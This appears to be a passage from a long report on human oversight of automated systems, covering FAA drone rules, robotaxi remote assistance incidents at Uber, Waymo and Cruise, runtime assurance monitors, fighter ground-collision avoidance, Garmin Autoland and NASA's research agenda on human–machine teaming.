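Some drone operators also object to losing manual control. *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that industry groups and many operators argue that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop. They also say it would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. DroneUp wants to keep the remote pilot role, or at least give coordinators more thorough training and a clearer title.

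The value of manual control depends on how many drones a person oversees. A skilled pilot inspecting a bridge with one drone knows where it is and what it was just doing, so may well be able to save it if something goes wrong. A coordinator with 20 drones would first have to work out which one was in trouble and why, and steering it by hand would take attention away from the other 19. The ban on joysticks therefore makes more sense for a delivery fleet than for an inspection crew.

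DroneXL (2025) published a proposed compromise that reflects this difference. It would leave most of Part 108 as it is but add separate rules for low-risk flights, with a certified pilot responsible for each one. The pilot would fly by hand or use a simple programmed route.

Supporters of the rule argue that routine service is not possible under the present system. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, calls that system a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has limited growth. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Keller Cliffton, chief executive of the delivery company Zipline, said investors need to know what the rules will be. These are good reasons to have a general rule, but they do not show that five hours' experience is enough for a coordinator.

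### An overdue final text

The FAA had not published the final rule by December 3, 2026. An executive order had set a deadline of February 1, but the 2025 government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed the work. In that round, from January 28 to February 11, the FAA asked about right of way and devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final rule since July 10, and the legal deadline for publishing it is December 7, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

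Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in 2026 that the published proposal was "very much what's coming". That suggests the two roles will remain largely unchanged. The right-of-way provisions are less certain because the FAA reopened discussion of them.

Operating data could settle part of the dispute over coordinators. Industry associations asked the FAA to recognise operators' safety records under existing waivers, but DLA Piper's summary gives no figures for how often people intervened or how many drones each oversaw. The proposal would require companies to report flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, failures of data services and damage above $500. The FAA's list does not include successful interventions, so if a coordinator turned a drone away before it entered a prohibited area, the company might have nothing to report,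 even though the flight had depended on the coordinator.

The FAA could get some of this information from other records. Companies would have to record the time and duration of each flight and the people assigned to it, which would show how many drones each coordinator had in the air at once. Manufacturers would have to collect flight data and keep them for at least two years. If those data included the coordinators' commands, the FAA could count how often they stepped in, but it would still have to find out which of those flights would have ended badly without the intervention.

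## Driverless taxis: from safety drivers to remote assistants

The companies developing driverless taxis began with an employee in the driver's seat of each test car. This safety driver was supposed to watch the road while the software drove, and take over if it made a mistake. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone.

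The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane, and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

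Uber worried that false detections would make the car brake violently, so its software held off braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver during that second. If the software then calculated that it could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

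Sounding the alarm earlier, when the software recognised the emergency, would hardly have helped, because the car was then about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. The driver had to notice the danger before the software recognised it, so the arrangement was safe only if she watched the road all the time.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough. This driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the weakness Bainbridge had described in control rooms. It also blamed Uber for assessing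 the risks poorly and failing to supervise its drivers.

Uber had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two employees in each car to one, who had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road.

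The company had some evidence that drivers were not always watching. Supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings of drivers, but they still caught 18 breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Most checks followed a report of a possible violation, so this number does not show how common the problem was. Still, the company should have questioned a design that relied on drivers' constant attention.

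When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also made the car depend less on its driver by keeping Volvo's emergency braking on, removing the one-second delay and updating the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

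### Three jobs for people outside the car

With nobody in the driver's seat, the software has to deal with emergencies by itself. People can still help from an office, in three ways:

- **Remote driving:** A person steers, accelerates and brakes over a radio link. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats continuous monitoring as a mandatory part of this job.
- **Remote assistance:** A person answers the software's questions or suggests a path, and the software continues to drive. The standard definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), describes help that a particular event triggers and that allows the trip to continue.
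- **Fleet monitoring:** A person watches the state of many cars, and may send a repair crew or pause the service.

Somebody at a desk with a mouse could be driving, if their commands directly control the car's movement, so the equipment doesn't determine which job a person is doing. The boundary between keeping a trip going and keeping it safe isn't always clear either, because a situation the software can't manage may be dangerous.

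In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only advise. The three robotaxi companies below described different limits on their remote staff.

| Company | What remote staff do | Remote driving | If help is late or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | None in service | The car keeps making its own decisions, and pulls over if it cannot keep a stable connection |
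| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and assess scenes or suggest paths on request | None | The car can pull over by itself |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or move the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | The software is meant to drive safely without help |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | None | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |

Waymo also developed a tool that lets a specialist make a stopped car creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Waymo's letter says its assistants do not watch cars in case they need to intervene. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it and then returns to a pool to wait for the next one. The car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

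The companies and the senator disagree about how much communication delay matters. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious problem for a remote driver trying to avoid a cyclist, but Waymo's software handles such emergencies without waiting for advice. For remote assistance, the time a person takes to understand the scene usually matters more than this delay. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", during which the situation on the road can change completely.

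A stationary car may also be waiting in a bad place. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which police officers or firefighters had to contact the remote staff or disable a car's self-driving system themselves. The remote assistant's role can therefore create work for people outside the taxi service who are already dealing with an emergency.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school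 bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

The software can check some kinds of advice better than others. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, and the software can keep the car stopped. Waymo has published a video of a car delaying a suggested manoeuvre for this reason. In Austin, though, the software requested the assistant's help with a fact that it could not determine with confidence. It had no independent way to check the answer, so when the assistant answered wrongly, the car left a safe stop and made an illegal manoeuvre.

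The senator's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The assistant's location makes the licence explanation less likely, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. Distraction, a poor view or a misunderstanding of the question could also explain the error. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, so remote staff are not the only people who make this mistake, but a faulty procedure or display can repeat it across a robotaxi company's fleet.

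To estimate the risk, an assessor would need to know how often assistants answer and how often they are wrong. Suppose a fleet's cars request help once every 100 miles and act on each answer. At Waymo's reported 4 million miles a week, that would be 40,000 answers. If one in 1,000 was wrong, the cars would receive 40 wrong answers a week. Most of these might do no harm, but the assessor would need evidence of that too.

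### The Cruise collision

Remote staff may also understand what is happening but be unable to act in time. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

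The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes for that investigation. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports its findings, including that the software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and had the car's own position wrong. According to Fortune (2024), the software labelled the event a side collision and the car began to pull over. Pulling over after a minor collision can be sensible because it clears the road, but here the car needed to stay where it was.

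People at Cruise may have recognised the collision more accurately than the software did. The Autopian quotes an interviewer's notes from the investigation, in which one remote assistant reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps. Another saw the car already pulling over. The investigators could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, so these accounts are not firm evidence that anyone realised in time that the woman was under the car.

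Even if the remote assistants had understood the situation perfectly, they might not have been able to stop the car, because it did not wait for their assessment. At walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds. In that time, an assistant would have had to recognise the danger, choose a command and send it, and the system would have had to let that command stop the manoeuvre. A safety case could not reasonably rely on an assistant intervening in time.

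A safer rule would keep the car still after any collision that might have trapped someone, until a person had checked. The software would then have to identify those collisions. Waymo's cars alert remote staff within about 100 milliseconds of a collision, but the company has designed them to pull over with or without confirmation. A fast alert gives staff more time to help, but the car's first movement still depends on how its software interprets the crash.

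Information also travelled slowly inside the company. Cruise's crisis team appears to have worked out only early the next morning that the car had dragged the woman, although some remote staff may have known sooner. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise's own statement, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Remote staff can be important witnesses even when they cannot prevent an accident, so companies need a reliable way to pass on what those staff saw.

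### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo had problems because its cars were waiting for human confirmation. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to continue. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

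The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, taxis all over the city needed checks at once. A storm could similarly make a whole fleet of delivery drones need help at the same time.

A rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total number. Waymo told Markey two months later that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time. If all 7,000 crossings had led to a request and each request had taken 30 seconds, 70 assistants could have answered them all in 50 minutes. But if 600 cars had asked within the same minute, the last would have waited more than four minutes. Fewer assistants may have been available for these requests, and some may have taken much longer.

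Delays can also create more work. A car that stops at a junction to wait for an answer may block the car behind it, whose software then has a new problem to solve. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

At a later city hearing, described by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), officials said that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services. One ambulance was 40 minutes late, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency workers. The surge had therefore overloaded both the cars' normal source of help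 and the hotline that officials needed when that help failed.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful for finding the cause, but a safety case has to cover both management and software, because the cars' software determined when they needed confirmation and the company determined how many people were available to give it.

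Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It later began giving the software information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions with less help. This should reduce requests in the next power cut. But with fewer checks, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake, so Waymo would need evidence that the cars cross safely without those checks. The update would not reduce a surge in requests caused by an earthquake or a mobile network failure.

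### What the safety figures measure

The companies' safety arguments rest mainly on the software. Aurora makes this argument most clearly in its letter, where it describes a safety requirement that a truck remain safe even if a remote specialist does not respond. If Aurora can show that its trucks meet this requirement, it can show that late answers are harmless without knowing how quickly or reliably specialists answer. It must show separately that wrong answers are harmless, because a truck that is safe without advice could still follow bad advice.

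Aurora and Zoox have published safety reports on their services, and Waymo publishes crash data. Waymo reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is much more direct evidence than a simulation or a promise about how staff will behave, because it comes from actual service and reflects the mistakes that cars and people made.

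But the figure measures the cars and their support staff together. The total could be the same whether remote assistants prevented many crashes, caused a few or made almost no difference. The figure is evidence about the service as it ran, so a company that halved its remote staff or doubled the number of cars could not assume that the crash rate would stay the same.

Crash rates also leave out some of the problems that remote assistance can cause. The car that passed the school bus did not crash, and a car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything. A safety case would also need to measure blocked emergency vehicles, illegal manoeuvres and long waits.

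The companies have not published data that isolate what remote staff contribute. All seven refused to reveal how often people intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said that this information, and its records of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, would help competitors. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of the software, because the cars resolve most requests themselves.

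Waymo's other figures give only an upper limit on the rate of requests, and the real rate could be far lower. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock and 4 million miles driven a week, the cars cover about 340 miles per assistant-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer one request about every three miles.

In 2025 the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including its training, and visited one of its centres. It confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to best practice and that the work counted as assistance, not driving. Such an audit can show that a company trains and supervises its staff properly, but it does not measure how often they make mistakes.

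Waymo probably has much of the data needed for one, because it logs every interaction and grades assistants on correctness and speed. It could also learn from requests that its cars resolve before an assistant answers. If assistants still answered a sample of these without seeing what the car had done, reviewers could compare both decisions with a recording of what happened next. This would show how often the car and the assistant were each wrong about the same scenes, though only in cases easy enough for the software to resolve alone. For harder cases, researchers could replay the scene in a simulator with and without the assistant's advice.

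### Who answers for the remote staff

American states regulate how people operate vehicles, while the federal government sets standards for the vehicles themselves. California requires training for remote operators under section 227.38(f) of its motor vehicle rules, which Zoox cited in its letter to Markey. The state can also suspend a company's permits, as it did with Cruise. A training rule gives an assessor some evidence that staff are competent, but it does not ensure that enough of them are available during a power cut.

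The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that there are no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies set their own limits on delay, and the average one-way delays they reported ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The office's February letter also said that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States.

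About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Waymo trains them on American road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States. Markey considers the overseas arrangement an unnecessary risk and plans a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote operators (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, which suggests that location alone would be a poor measure of safety. Regulators would learn more from reports of how often staff answer, how long cars wait and how many answers are wrong.

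Britain has started by setting out who is responsible. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with no "user in charge", meaning nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. A licensed operator then has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A separate authorised company, often the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The Act leaves the detailed licensing requirements to regulations.

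The duty to detect problems involves more than answering cars' requests for help. The Cruise software had misread the collision, so a service that responded only to the car's requests could have missed the danger. A British operator could use software to look for such cases instead of having a person watch every car. But to justify its staffing, it would need to show how it finds cars in trouble that have not requested help, and how many such cars its staff can deal with at once.

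## Aircraft that keep themselves safe when nobody aboard can fly

A driverless taxi in trouble can often stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft has to stay in the air until it reaches somewhere to land. If the only people aboard are passengers, or specialists with another job to do, nobody can take over the controls, so the safety argument has to show that something other than a pilot will prevent an accident.

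One candidate is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor watches a complex controller during the flight and takes over before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The proofs about the air-taxi copilot required engineers to examine its rules before flight. With runtime assurance, they can leave much of the complex software unexamined. A tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describes four parts:

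- **Primary controller:** This does the ordinary flying. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person.
- **Backup controller:** This carries out one or a few simple manoeuvres, such as braking to a stop, or levelling the wings and climbing.
- **Monitor:** Many times a second, this predicts what would happen if the vehicle followed the primary controller's next command and the backup then took over.
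- **Switch:** If the predicted path stays within the limits, the switch passes on the primary controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the backup's.

The prediction is necessary because a vehicle can be within its limits when it is already too late to avoid a crash. In an example from the tutorial, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The switch therefore has to happen while the backup manoeuvre can still succeed.

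### Fifty metres from the boundary

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards the edge of the area it may use. Its backup manoeuvre is to brake to a hover, slowing by 5 metres per second every second. The command takes half a second to have any effect. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the drone needs

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

which is 10 metres for the delay plus 40 for the braking. The backup must take over at least 50 metres from the boundary. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone covers 2 metres between checks, so the switch may have to happen as early as 52 metres out. At half the speed, the drone needs only 15 metres.

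A remote pilot who took four seconds to respond would need 120 metres at the higher speed. Replacing that pilot with an automatic backup lets the drone safely use another 70 metres of its area.

The calculation is only accurate if its inputs are. If a tailwind reduces braking to 4 metres per second every second, a drone that starts braking 50 metres from the boundary will cross it at about 9 metres per second. Engineers can add a buffer or assume the worst braking they expect, but the backup will then interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

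### What engineers have to prove

Engineers must show that whenever the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge, the backup could still keep the vehicle within its limits. The backup manoeuvre also has to end somewhere safe. A drone can hover or land, while an aeroplane that cannot hover might circle in clear airspace until its fuel runs low. They also need evidence that the sensors are accurate, that the monitor finishes its calculation in time, that the switch works and that the real vehicle moves roughly as the model predicts.

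The backup controller may not even need to be verified. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version in which the monitor checks each escape path the backup generates and stores the latest one that passed. If the backup then fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the stored one.

The proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain the controller without repeating the proof. This is attractive for machine learning, but the tutorial warns against relying on runtime assurance without any confidence in the primary controller. By the same calculation as for pilots' rescues, if the primary controller heads for a catastrophe once every 100 hours, the protection must fail no more than once in 10 million such cases.

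An abrupt switch can wear out equipment and alarm passengers, so some designs intervene gradually. Many use a control barrier function, a formula for the remaining safety margin. In its simplest form, the rule is

rate at which the margin shrinks ≤ *α* × remaining margin

where *α* is a constant that engineers choose. If *α* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from a danger zone may close in at up to 100 metres per second, and one 100 metres away at no more than 10. At the edge it may not move closer at all. The software chooses the permitted command that differs least from what the operator or primary controller wanted.

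*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of a related method on a full-scale aeroplane, a modified F-16 fighter. As the aircraft approached a limit, the software mixed more and more of a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, it enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is good evidence that the protection can handle bad commands, but they came from a pilot who could still fly the aircraft.

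### An analyst alone with an automated pilot

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* describes a 2024 experiment at Georgia Tech by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues with 28 participants, most of whom couldn't fly. Participants sat one at a time in a simulated aircraft cabin, each playing an intelligence analyst looking for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. An automated pilot flew the aircraft, and the analyst could redirect it by clicking on a map. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

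The study compared two versions of the automated pilot. The Waypoint version flew a set search pattern, even when that took it through an enemy's range, unless the analyst sent it elsewhere. The Collision Avoidance version used control barrier functions to steer around the danger zones by itself. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper, gives the two levels of difficulty as 10 ships moving at 5 knots and 20 ships moving at 15 knots. It analyses 27 participants, of whom 22 had no flight experience and only one had a pilot's licence.

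| | Waypoint | Collision Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the aircraft out of range | The analyst | The automated pilot |
| Damage with few ships | Negligible | Negligible |
| Damage with many ships | Higher | Very low, unless the protection failed |
| Time to finish | Shorter | Longer |
| Spread of the middle half of scores, many ships (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed a question on the situation, many ships | 70.3% | 44.4% |

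The score gave damage and time equal weight. A later paper from the team reports that the extra time could be as much as 20%.

The protection also failed in some of the busy flights. When several danger zones overlapped or closed in, the software sometimes found no command that satisfied every limit. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into range of the enemy's weapons unless the analyst rerouted it. Five outliers on the study's damage chart come from such failures, and the chart omits another five extreme scores. If each participant flew this scenario once, as in the companion paper, the failures caused damage in nearly one flight in five, possibly more.

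Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that runtime assurance can guarantee a predictable range of safety even with the least trained operator. The narrow spread of scores weakly supports this conclusion, because it covers only the middle half of the flights. A failure that ruins one flight in five can fall entirely outside that half, and a safety case has to account for the worst flights.

The lower pass rate suggests that analysts knew less about the situation when the automated pilot handled the danger. This would fit Bainbridge's account of people who monitor automation, but the test was crude. Participants answered only one question after each flight, and the study's example questions differ between the two versions. After the busy Waypoint flight, participants had to say how many enemy ships had appeared. After the busy Collision Avoidance flight, they had to say which quarter of the area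 had the fewest ships. The pass rate may have been lower only because the second question was harder.

Workload rose with the number of ships, but the companion paper found no significant difference in mental demand, time pressure or effort between the versions of the automated pilot. Frustration did differ, and was highest with a third version that could refuse the analyst's requests without giving a reason. A fourth version required the analyst to review the search patterns that the software suggested. On busy flights, the analyst's awareness was best with this version, perhaps because it gave the analyst a reason to study the map.

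Participants liked the protection but trusted it less after they saw it fail. Most said that in real life they would let the automated pilot handle general navigation but would be reluctant to rely on it near enemy ships. The team's slides, *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots* (2024), also report that participants valued help with avoiding danger as long as they kept authority over where the aircraft went.

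### Adjusting the protection to the person

*Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up study with 21 participants that aimed to recover the lost time. Glasses tracked where the analyst was looking. While the analyst watched the main display, the software gradually raised *α* to as much as 100 times its lowest value, which let the aircraft approach ships faster and pass closer to them. When the analyst looked away, the software lowered *α* again.

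This version kept damage low without lengthening the mission. Participants rated its workload lower than the Waypoint version's but higher than ordinary Collision Avoidance's. The experiment did not test the earlier failures, because the ships stood still and the researchers had placed them so that the software could always find a safe command.

The method also treats looking at the display as paying attention to the flight. In the 2024 study, participants looked at the display more when there were many ships, but their awareness did not improve. An analyst identifying a ship may stare at the screen without noticing where the aircraft is going, and the software would then relax the protection.

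The team has since tried other crews and other ways of preparing them. In *Human-AI Interaction in Autonomous Medical Evacuation Helicopters*, Doda, Feigh and colleagues (2025) had 22 people with medical qualifications but no aviation training care for a patient while an automated pilot flew. The participants faced emergencies that included an empty fuel tank and an engine failure. The researchers report that these novices could still carry out evacuations effectively, which is encouraging because a medical crew needs to focus on the patient.

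*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of introducing 60 people to an AI that flew a second aircraft alongside theirs. Participants who read a six-page description adopted good strategies fastest, but they became so cautious that their scores were limited. Those who practised with the AI took more risks and reported understanding it less well. The type of introduction therefore affected how people behaved as well as what they knew, so a safety case would have to specify the training along with the software.

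Agbeyibor's doctoral thesis, summarised in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, concludes that the automated pilot should adapt to the person's state, and that the person needs to know the pilot's plans, reasoning and uncertainties. In the thesis's last experiment, giving people more of this information improved performance.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the best-known runtime assurance system in service, protects trained pilots from such crashes when they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take in a recovery. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings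 level and pulls up hard.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. No warning could have helped, because the only person who could act on it was unconscious.

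The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a recovery that starts within those 1.5 seconds should not annoy anyone.

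Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service, a test team flew it for 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*, probably as of a later date. The F-35 has had the system since 2019.

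These rescues are easier to count than those by airline pilots because the system has to record every activation. But calculating a failure rate would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 pilot flies into the ground. That would be a large improvement for pilots who rarely do so. But if an unverified controller flew at the ground once every 1,000 hours, a system that missed one case in 50 would still allow a crash every 50,000 hours.

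Auto GCAS needs no input from the pilot during the recovery, but the pilot has to leave it switched on and choose a suitable level of protection before the flight, and somebody has to fly the aircraft home afterwards. It also stays inactive during landings. In December 2014 an F-16 pilot died after becoming disoriented on a landing approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and a system with that restriction might not have saved him.

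### A button for the passengers

Garmin's emergency Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it by pressing one button if the pilot collapses, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, tells air traffic control about the emergency and lands the aircraft. This backup is far more complicated than a five-second pull-up, so engineers have more to verify.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, near Denver. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, and Autoland activated automatically. The pilots were conscious, and heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that they put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged. It landed the aircraft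 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, and nobody was hurt.

Early coverage, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, incorrectly said that a pilot had been incapacitated. Two trained people watched the landing throughout and could have taken over, so it did not test Autoland's most demanding use. By the method used earlier for missed rescues, one success in one attempt rules out only a failure rate above 95%, so confidence in the system still has to come almost entirely from its certification tests.

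Pressing the button takes little skill, but the passenger must judge whether it is needed. Even pilots can be slow to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A passenger in the back might take much longer, or hesitate to take control from a pilot who could be resting. Automatic activation reduces reliance on the passenger's judgement if the aircraft can detect the problem, as it did when the cabin lost pressure.

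### Where the protection runs out

All of these systems enforce limits that somebody has written down and sensors can measure, such as a minimum height above mapped terrain. It is much harder to write a limit that captures whether an airport is a good choice for a sick passenger. A monitor that checks only the listed limits also cannot replace a pilot's ability to save the aircraft when something happens that nobody foresaw.

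The backup also needs a safe place to send the aircraft. Two limits can conflict, for instance when an aircraft can avoid the ground only by entering forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, which may break the other limit. Another looks for a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Neither design will help if a damaged aircraft can no longer follow the backup's commands.

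False activations can be worse than no protection, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. To avoid acting on faulty data, Auto GCAS stays inactive when it detects a failure in a system it relies on. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

Those precautions assume that a pilot can fly without the protection. If only an analyst or passengers are aboard and the system shuts down when a sensor fails, nobody aboard can keep the aircraft safe. Engineers would need to provide enough independent sensors to keep the system working, and decide whether a person who cannot fly should have an off switch.

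Automatic protection may also lead people to take more risks or stop watching for trouble. The Georgia Tech analysts who flew into danger zones had usually seen the automated pilot avoid them, so they had little reason to expect a failure. The software could have sounded an alarm, because it can detect when its calculation has no solution. An alarm would have given the analyst a few seconds to choose another route, although in some of those flights there may have been no safe route left.

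## Is teaming the main barrier? NASA's 2025 research agenda and other views

Experiments like those at Georgia Tech each test one kind of crew with one kind of automation. A wider programme would have to say which questions matter most and in what order to answer them. Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, a NASA memorandum, proposed research on five subjects:

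1. How a team of people and machines performs as a whole.
2. What happens when designers give people and machines new roles.
3. How well people in these teams cope with dangers that nobody foresaw.
4. How to show that AI components are correct and do no harm in other ways.
5. What makes communication between people and machines clear, timely and accurate.

Neogi and colleagues, the same five authors, explained their reasoning in a conference paper a month later. They argue that engineers cannot assess what happens when a function fails until somebody has decided which functions the aircraft has, and that this depends on what the person will do. For example, a pilot who looks out for other traffic needs a good window, but if software does this instead, the aircraft needs a detection function, and the hazard assessment has to include that function's failure.

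They then argue that nobody can predict how a new role for people will affect safety without knowing what people contribute in their current one. Finally, they say that the research must come before the standards, because without it nobody knows what the standards should contain.

The point about functions is hard to dispute, although a designer can simply decide what the person's role is. Research is needed to find out whether people can perform that role.

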